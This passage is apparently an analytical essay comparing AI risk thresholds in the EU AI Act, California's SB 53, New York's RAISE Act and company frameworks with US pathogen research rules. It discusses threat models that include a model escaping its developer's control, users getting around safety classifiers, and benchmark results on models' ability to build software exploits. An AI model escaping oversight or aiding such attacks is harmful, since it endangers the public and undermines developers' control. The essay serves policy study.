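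Only those numbers measure severity directly, but both states instead use the amount of computation to decide which companies their laws cover.

### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to do this, but 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days.

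The developer does the counting and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The developer of a designated model has to test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

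*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. But it notes that developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early, and recommends it as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The nearest equivalent in biology would be a rule requiring inspections of every laboratory above a certain budget, whatever it studies. Such a rule would cover many harmless laboratories and miss small, dangerous ones, but it would leave little room for argument about whether it applied.

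A compute threshold also has one advantage over the select-agent list. It does not depend on a list of known dangers, so it can cover a model that is dangerous in a way nobody foresaw, as long as the model was trained with enough compute.

A fixed training-compute threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's capability over time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. A model just under the EU's threshold today may therefore be more capable than one that was well over it in 2024.

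The Act considers severity after a model crosses the threshold. It requires developers to take measures proportionate to the risks, considering both "severity and probability", as Koessler and colleagues note. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which describes how the company identifies and handles catastrophic risks. The rule therefore begins with a count of arithmetic steps but relies heavily on thresholds that the companies write themselves.

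### Company capability thresholds

A capability threshold is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework based on such thresholds in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

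The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise do the job. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) had revised the higher threshold in May to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

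OpenAI's framework has a similar pair of thresholds. A model is "High" if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help beyond what they could have found anyway. It is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

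Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets a cyberattack threshold that applies when a model provides enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies this threshold as outcome-based, because it depends on how much harm the model would add. It classifies OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based, because they depend only on what the model can do.

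Suppose a model can automate attacks on well-defended networks, but its developer gives it only to a few trusted security firms. The model would meet OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, but it might add too little expected harm to meet Google DeepMind's. Because expected harm depends on probability as well as severity, Google DeepMind's wording is closer to the ordinary definition of risk than to a severity-based trigger, although it contains no numbers.

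OpenAI uses ability as a stand-in for severity. It tracks a type of ability only if that ability could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its staff then work backwards from the harm to describe what a model would have to be able to do. Anthropic includes severity in the threshold itself, which requires that any weapons involved could be catastrophic.

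To meet the likelihood condition in OpenAI's framework, a harm must be "plausible", meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway to it. This is a weaker test than "reasonably anticipated" in the 2024 pathogen policy, since a pathway can exist and still be very unlikely. Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI considers how likely severe harm would be in actual use, with its safeguards in place. The pathogen rules likewise consider the chance of an accident only after the trigger is met.

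AI triggers, like those for pathogens, can be vaguely worded. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, points out that the High threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or one that enables all of them. GAO's auditors had a similar complaint about the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in pathogen policy. Even if a threshold were perfectly clear, testing whether a model has crossed it would still be a problem.

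### Harmful compared with what?

The companies' AI thresholds mostly depend on whether a model adds to the dangers that already exist. In this respect, they are better designed than the executive order that led NIH to suspend tuberculosis research, which had no such test for experiments. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's higher threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI.

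The fixed dates matter because small increases in uplift can add up. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, ten releases in a row could each add a little uplift without crossing the threshold, even if the tenth was far more dangerous than the first.

Companies do consider current conditions at a later stage. OpenAI considers "marginal risk", or how much risk its model adds when other developers' models are also available. Anthropic may use the same argument to justify going ahead, but if the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. A developer can therefore admit that its model has crossed a threshold and still conclude that releasing it adds little risk. This may well be true for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising even though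 each company adds only a little.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, its framework requires it to halt further development.

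An OpenAI model first reached a Critical threshold in 2026, for cyberattacks rather than biology. OpenAI initially announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence about its forthcoming model Astra as preliminary. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release.

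Those announcements express different degrees of confidence. "Cannot rule out" resembles "could potentially result" in the 2026 pathogen policy, which triggers a review. A finding that the model meets the threshold resembles the policy's "achieves", which triggers a ban on funding, but for Astra that finding led to more safeguards and a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the April 2025 thresholds may soon be replaced.

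Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's assessment of a risk is adequate. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. It plans to keep its current protections for models that cross the lower biological threshold, and to extend them to more kinds of use for models that cross the higher one.

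Anthropic also has thresholds for AI that could sabotage important work and for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Its 2025 policy described worrying cyber abilities without settling what should happen if a model had them, and Anterola and colleagues note that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for such abilities, but a model that matched Astra's would not trigger a dedicated threshold there, a gap that is hard to justify on grounds of severity.

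### Harm definitions in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

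The definition therefore covers autonomous behaviour as well as misuse, whereas a rule about viruses only needs to cover what people do with them. But it leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by a tenth, the extra $50 billion would be 50 times California's $1 billion figure. Yet it might come from millions of small frauds, none of which would count. The 2026 pathogen policy is broader in this respect because it allows smaller effects to be added together.

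New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but Anterola and colleagues now give the same thresholds for both states, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

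The law can apply to a company that has not come close to these figures. SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, as the law defines them, and must report on those risks before releasing a new model.

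*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is unclear. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company can break a promise to halt development at a precise threshold but probably can't break a promise to "consider appropriate measures."

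The rules differ widely in how they describe severity and likelihood:

| Rule | What sets off its duties | How bad the harm must be | How plausible the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | No figure | The law presumes the risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for most duties | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
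| OpenAI, High biological threshold | Help for novices | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Someone can identify a causal pathway |
| Anthropic, lower biological threshold | Help for people with basic training | "Catastrophic damages" | "Serious potential" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber threshold | Enough uplift for high-impact attacks | "Severe scale" | Enough to raise expected harm |
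| US pathogen policy of 2026 | One of seven research outcomes | "Significant negative societal consequences" | "Substantial risk" of the outcome for a ban, "could potentially result" for review |

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is at least 40 times California's threshold for catastrophe in the number of people harmed and 200 times in dollars of damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would count as a catastrophe under California's law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. Partly because of such differences, the companies keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's law and the EU's code of practice, but still bases its own decisions on the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, which includes threats to human existence and the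 destabilisation of global systems, and handles the statutory definitions elsewhere.

None of these rules sets a maximum acceptable probability, though rules in some older industries do. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to have more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of killing a member of the public. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies on how well they defined the risk they were willing to accept, and every company scored below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

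Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to set limits of this kind, but mainly as a guide to where capability thresholds should go, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide anything on their own. Anterola and colleagues have since tried to make such estimates by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm it would do, much as Lipsitch and Inglesby did for laboratory accidents. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but found too little evidence on biological weapons to support a number. This lack of evidence is a decent argument for keeping a trigger based on ability and severity for biological weapons, and essentially the same argument supports the pathogen rule.

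### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's original policy is the most visible example of borrowing from biology. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels, the four grades of protection that American laboratories use when they handle germs.

Each biosafety level adds to the precautions of the one below. At level 1, staff work on open benches with microbes that are not known to make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for microbes that pose a moderate hazard. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, and it requires restricted entry and air that flows into the laboratory rather than out. Level 4 is for exotic microbes that are often fatal and usually have no vaccine or treatment. Staff there wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

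Anthropic copied from biology the numbered safety levels and the principle that protection should increase with danger. In the 2023 version, ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little that a search engine couldn't. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

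American guidelines sort germs into four "risk groups" by how dangerous they are, and laboratories into four biosafety levels by how well they contain germs. The two numbers often match, but a procedure that sprays droplets into the air may need more protection than a routine test on the same germ. Anthropic did not at first copy this distinction. It used "ASL" (AI Safety Level) for both the model and its safeguards, so an ASL-3 model was one that needed ASL-3 protection. In October 2024 it separated them, using "capability thresholds" to describe models and "ASL" only for a set of safeguards.

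The ladder of levels weakened further in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. It explained that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. A model might be excellent at chemistry but mediocre at working unsupervised, and that difference would be lost in a single number.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the February 2026 rewrite, described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The rewrite dropped the unconditional promise and stopped setting AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for future models. Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has, because it found listing specific controls for future abilities "overly rigid". For future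 models, it asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. It also separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow unilaterally. It fears that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. That is fair, but it also shows how little of the biosafety model was left. Anthropic could redefine ASL-3 without any outside body's agreement, whereas a laboratory cannot redefine biosafety level 3 because its competitors have cheaper ventilation. In May 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Its reason, which may be sound, was that the main danger came from many users getting around the model's safeguards,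 and the few employees who might be able to steal the model made little difference to that danger.

### Containment and review are different things

Biosafety levels specify how staff can do their work safely. The government's oversight of enhanced pathogens uses triggers for review, which determine when someone else must decide whether the work should be done at all. People comparing AI with biology often mistake biosafety levels for this oversight.

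An experiment's containment level does not determine whether it needs federal review. Research on natural Ebola virus takes place at biosafety level 4, but the 2017 framework did not send it to the federal panel, because nobody had enhanced the virus. Fouchier's altered flu virus was kept at level 3 with extra protection, which is less containment than Ebola requires, yet it was the sort of work the panel existed to review. NIH suspended the tuberculosis projects in 2025 because of a new definition, not because containment had failed.

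ASL-3 is a containment standard, but AI companies usually want the public to use their models, whereas a biosafety laboratory tries to keep a germ away from the public. ASL-3 therefore combines security against theft with classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Virologists have no equivalent to these classifiers because they don't offer the public supervised access to viruses.

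Anthropic's policy came to resemble the federal review of pathogen research more closely when the company moved away from biosafety levels. Anthropic must now explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, one of the questions that the federal panel had to answer under the 2017 framework. Some researchers have proposed going further and applying the government's criteria for dual-use biology research to language models. But Anthropic's executives judge their own company's models, whereas the federal panel examined other people's experiments. An outside review is compulsory only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or when a risk report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research omits information that readers would need to judge the risk.

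On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold for automating AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this conclusion on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Its policy allows a conclusion based on expectations because the threshold covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The biology standard "reasonably anticipated" similarly lets officials act before an experiment has produced anything.

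The consequences for Anthropic are much milder than for a virologist, who must stop at once if a project starts to look like DGOF research. Anthropic's policy calls for security research, detailed logs of its AI development and further tests of its models' behaviour, and the company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. It did not need anyone's permission to continue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), has since proposed legislation that would add outside testing and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

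## Can the danger of an AI model be reduced to a few traits?

A capability threshold is useful only if the developer can name in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous. The pathogen rules rest on a similar assumption about viruses, which mostly holds because a few traits account for most of the danger of any virus.

### Why a short list works for pathogens

A pandemic could begin with a laboratory accident, a theft, a deliberate release or a chance infection on a farm. In each case, the germ then has to infect someone, spread from that person to others, and keep spreading despite immunity and treatment.

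Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, which is how many people each infected person infects on average. If 100 people catch a virus whose reproduction number is 0.5, they infect about 50 others, who infect about 25, and the outbreak ends after roughly 200 cases. If the number is 2 and nothing slows the virus, the twentieth round of infections alone includes more than 100 million people.

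A virus's death toll depends on how many people catch it and what share of them die, so the 2017 definition could use just two traits, transmissibility and virulence. The 2024 policy added the ability to overcome immunity, which matters largely because it increases the number of people a virus can infect.

In the 2025 paper *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues described toxins and non-transmissible pathogens as "self-limited". Anthrax, for example, can kill many of the people who breathe in its spores, but they almost never pass it on.

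With a list of traits, officials also don't have to guess at motives. They can assess whether an experiment would make a virus more transmissible without knowing who might release it or why.

The list has gaps. In the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government added a footnote to the first of the seven outcomes to clarify that it includes "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Such an organism would be entirely new, so it doesn't fit easily into a list of ways to enhance an existing germ. But the footnote is a small addition, and the list has changed little since 2007.

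### Translating the list for language models

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) tried to write the same kind of list for AI. They started with seven categories from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that someone could misuse. These categories are nearly the same as the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. For each category, they proposed a counterpart for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

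| Biological category | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent's effects more harmful | Disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces fact-checking, watermarks and content moderation |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Behaves in unpredictable or undetectable ways, with no robust means of control |
| Increases stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate | Disguises malicious code, and produces harmful text faster than people can control it |
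| Alters host range or tropism | Makes attacks cheaper, so that more people can carry them out |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | Makes people dependent on AI and erodes trust in sources of information |
| Creates a new agent or re-creates an extinct one | Develops new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

The analogy is strongest for the first pair. A scientist can make a virus deadlier and a model can make a cyberattack more effective, so in both cases an existing danger gets worse. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that a toxin, unlike a model, is harmful in itself. This matters for testing because testers can learn a lot about how much harm a virus could do by measuring its virulence, but a test of how persuasively a model writes measures its usefulness to a charity as much as to a fraudster.

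The last pair also works in part, because a model can write new malicious code. But AI has no obvious equivalent to bringing back an extinct virus.

The second pair is mostly a metaphor. Immunity is the body's response to a particular germ, and a laboratory can measure how much of it a modified virus escapes. Fact-checking and content moderation are done by people, who can change their methods. It would be hard to design a test that shows when AI has weakened society's immunity to false information, even if the claim could be reasonable. The AI version also lacks the biological category's exclusion for work with a clinical or agricultural justification.

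In the fifth pair, "host range" describes the victims, meaning the species that can fall ill, whereas its counterpart describes the attackers. Grinbaum and Adomaitis worried that models were becoming so cheap to reproduce that almost anyone could misuse one. Their main example was Alpaca, an inexpensive model from Stanford University. But the Stanford team had adapted a model that Meta had trained at much greater cost, so Alpaca is better evidence that models are cheap to adapt than that they are cheap to build.

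The fourth pair seems misplaced, because disguising malicious code is a way to evade detection, which belongs to the third category. A closer counterpart to transmissibility would be malware's ability to copy itself from one computer to another. Security researchers can count the machines it infects, much as epidemiologists count cases.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis concluded that research on language models in general qualifies as "dual-use research of concern", because the potential for misuse is always present in a model, even if its users don't know about it. They also called language models a "generalist technology", whose outputs are useful in so many settings that some harmful uses will be impossible to foresee. On this view, nobody can separate dangerous language model projects from harmless ones by topic.

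They recommended independent testing, publication of the results and clearer rules about who is responsible when something goes wrong, but did not want a ban. They also hoped the label would make politicians and the public take the technology's effects more seriously. The label might help with these aims, but it doesn't work as a trigger for extra scrutiny. The biological categories select a small part of the life sciences for that scrutiny. If the AI categories cover the whole field, an official still needs another way to decide which models to examine first.

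Grinbaum and Adomaitis offered a possible solution in the same paper. They pointed out that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to blame the manufacturers, so the possibility of misuse alone can't be enough. One criterion they considered was a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Had they applied it to each row of their table, it would probably have removed toxic language and ordinary mistakes. It would have kept cyberattacks and help with weapons, which is close to the list that AI companies use.

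Grinbaum and Adomaitis also noticed a problem with weighing risks against benefits, which the pathogen rules require. A flu experiment has a stated purpose, such as helping to choose vaccine strains, and reviewers can ask whether it is worth the danger. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to weigh in this way. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite an analysis that identified 21 types of harm from language models, but they consider the benefits difficult to quantify.

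### How many ways in are there?

In the online essay *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim argues that this sort of translation goes wrong because the two dangers have different "attack surfaces", a computer security term for all the points where an attack can get in. Pathogens attack their hosts' bodies, which change slowly, have evolved defences over a very long time and are the subject of huge amounts of research. AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy, courts and politics, as well as through people's bodies. Few of these systems evolved to resist attack, and nobody fully understands how they depend on one another.

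A reader correctly replied that pathogens can also harm agriculture and ecosystems. The 2026 policy counts damage to both. Manheim answered that crops and wild animals are hosts too, so the same reasoning applies to them. A wheat disease might cause a famine, a trade dispute and a change of government, but it has to infect wheat first. A test only has to cover this narrow route, even though the consequences are very broad.

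Another reader doubted that immunologists would describe their field as well understood. To find out whether a new vaccine ingredient would make the immune system attack the body, an honest expert would recommend laboratory tests and then trials. Manheim accepted that the uncertainty is large, but thought it mattered that biologists agree on methods for finding the answer, even if they are expensive. Manheim thought nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. That goes too far, since companies do find dangerous abilities before release, but AI has no equivalent of a clinical trial that experts generally accept as settling whether a system is safe.

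Manheim's other contrasts are about institutions. Countries have banned biological weapons by treaty, doctors have to report certain diseases, and decades of work have made laboratory accidents less common. Virologists also have a personal reason to follow safety rules, because they would often be the first to fall ill. Manheim found little of this in AI, though some of the gap has since closed. The EU, for instance, now requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Governments can build more such institutions, but they can do little to reduce the number of possible routes of attack.

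A third critic thought it was meaningless to ask whether the similarities outweigh the differences, because the answer depends on what someone is trying to prove. This seems right, and Manheim partly agreed. He didn't object to saying that COVID-19 showed the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially, but he did object to the general claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

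A severity-based trigger would ideally test for a step that every route to catastrophe shares. In AI, the best candidate is probably the training of a very capable model, which is roughly what compute thresholds are meant to detect. But nearly everything useful that AI does also depends on that step. For pathogens, infection is a much better step to test, because hardly anyone wants a more infectious virus for its own sake.

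### Hacking skills that came with coding skills

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview is some of the best evidence that dangerous abilities come with general ones. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that this general-purpose model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

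Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general strength in reasoning and in writing code with little supervision. *Claude Project Glasswing*, another Anthropic page, called them "a direct result of that broader capability", since a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find its weaknesses. Neither statement rules out some training on security problems. But the same model had the highest scores of any at the time on a range of ordinary programming tests, as one would expect if the company's explanation is right.

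Outside analysis has confirmed part of this account. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen cybersecurity tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of those tests measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose sharply in April and May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

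The ability to exploit software flaws, as distinct from finding them, may be a trait narrow enough to regulate. Programmers need to find flaws to fix them, but far fewer people need to turn one into a complete attack. The ability to do so was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access to Mythos Preview, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 21 cases, while no other model did so in any case under the same conditions.

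In a second test with 898 flaws, the model succeeded 157 times within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues found improvements on all three kinds of software tested, so even this narrower skill seems fairly general. They expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. In October, it expanded a programme that lets security professionals apply to use its most capable models with fewer of the usual blocks.

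In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic stated that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had not required it to withhold the model. It judged the overall catastrophic risk under that policy to be low. The most serious reason to withhold the model was its cyber danger, which had no capability threshold because Anthropic had dropped the cyber category two months earlier. Anthropic still noticed the danger and chose to act on it.

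### Can a developer take the hacking skills out?

Even if general progress brings dangerous skills, a developer might be able to remove them afterwards or avoid teaching them. Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, tried to avoid teaching hacking skills to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, copy and modify. It announced the change in October 2026, amid growing fears that more autonomous AI would make hacking much easier, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

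Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results of the company's own test on real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
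| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the removal of the material, the new model would have gained 57 percentage points over its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by less than 10 points, or about a sixth. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. It also came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of ordinary coding work, so Moonshot had kept most of the dangerous skill along with nearly all of the model's ordinary coding ability.

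The same numbers can also be read as more favourable to the cuts. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The cuts could matter more than the drop in the score suggests if the extra failures were on the hardest flaws, which may be the ones only skilled attackers can exploit today. Moonshot's figures don't show whether that was the case.

A more thorough removal might also have worked better. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 a lot more training. If it filtered only the new material, the model could have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. But filtering a whole training set for hacking would be difficult, because much ordinary writing about software explains how programs fail and how to repair them. Removing all of it would probably make the model worse at programming.

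A would-be attacker could instead use DeepSeek's model, which did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test. Safeguards on one open-weight model do little to reduce the overall risk if another is just as easy to download, and nobody can recall either one.

### The case for a short list anyway

The companies that write capability thresholds know that their models have many uses, but they track only a few dangers. A decent argument for this is that a model could help with thousands of kinds of wrongdoing, but very few could cause enough harm to meet the companies' definitions of severity. Much of the attack surface that Manheim describes might then matter less, because most attacks on most institutions fall well short of a catastrophe.

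But the entries on such a list are much broader than the traits of a virus. "Cyberattacks" is an entire field. Cheng and colleagues needed separate tests for web browsers, operating systems and the automated contracts that people use to trade cryptocurrency, and a model could be good at one and poor at another. A reviewer of a virus experiment can ask a few questions and expect the answers to stay relevant for years, but someone testing a model for hacking has to keep adding new targets.

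The list also depends on foresight. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from it too soon, and a list of misuses may leave out harms that nobody intends. Still, Anthropic discovered what Mythos Preview could do because its staff kept testing for cyberattack capabilities. A short list seems to be a good guide to what developers should test first, as long as they don't treat everything else as safe.

### Models built for biology

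The comparison with pathogens works much better for specialised biological AI models. These learn from genetic sequences, protein structures and similar data roughly the way a chatbot learns from text. They can predict what a change to a protein will do, or propose a new protein.

Pannu and colleagues matched categories of dual-use research with abilities of such models, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis had done for language models, but they didn't need metaphors. Transmissibility keeps its literal meaning, and the question is now whether a model, rather than an experiment, would help someone enhance it. They knew of one such ability that scientists had fully realised and validated, the design of virus variants that evade immunity. Others were under active development.

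Pannu and colleagues recommended testing what a model can do rather than tying the tests to a list of named pathogens, partly because such lists can make people feel safer than they are. They would start with abilities that could help someone create a transmissible agent and cause a pandemic in people, or something similar in animals or plants. They acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice pays more attention to common, less serious accidents, but they argue that testing a model for every possible misuse would take too much effort, so testers should begin with the worst ones.

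Removing data also works better on specialised models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes two cases in which developers left virus data out of a model's training. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, and the genetic model Evo 2 did poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect people. No general skill made up for the missing data, whereas Kimi's coding ability apparently did. But some of the paper's authors found that further training on such data improved Evo 2's predictions, so leaving the data out offers less protection if others can get both the model and the data.

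For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want to control access to the data itself. They propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels":

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below (most biological data, with no restrictions) |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and evasion of detection, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
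| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in families likely to infect people |
| 4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, in families likely to cause human pandemics |

The names imitate biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated. The content comes mostly from the rules on risky experiments, including the likelihood condition. Data belongs to a level if someone could "reasonably" anticipate that it would teach a model the traits in question, so the scheme may lead to the same disagreements that GAO found over that wording. The proposal calls for technical documents that turn the broad categories into objective ones.

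At the higher levels, researchers might have to work in a secure computing environment. They would run their programs there and could take out only results that had passed a check. The restrictions would apply to newly created data, and officials would lift them for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. That exception would avoid the problem CDC faced in deciding whether to list the COVID-19 virus.

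The proposal assumes that a model needs data about a trait to learn about it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. Several models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence, without laboratory measurements of its traits. If larger models can work out transmissibility or virulence from ordinary data, the levels would need revision, and biological models would start to look more like Mythos Preview.

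The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. Pannu and colleagues describe chatbots that operate specialised protein-design tools for users, which could let less experienced people use those tools. Testing either model alone might not reveal the dangers of combining them.

Biological models fit the pathogen rules closely, but governments pay less attention to them than to general models. A 2023 U.S. executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research.

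### Why the 2026 policy leaves most computational work alone

The 2026 pathogen policy could have filled this gap, but it exempts most purely computational research. The U.S. Government text states no reason for the exemption, but the definition of DGOF research provides one, since it covers only research "with a biological agent" and a computer design isn't an agent. As long as someone has to make the agent before it can infect anyone, officials can leave the design work alone and step in when a proposal includes plans to make it.

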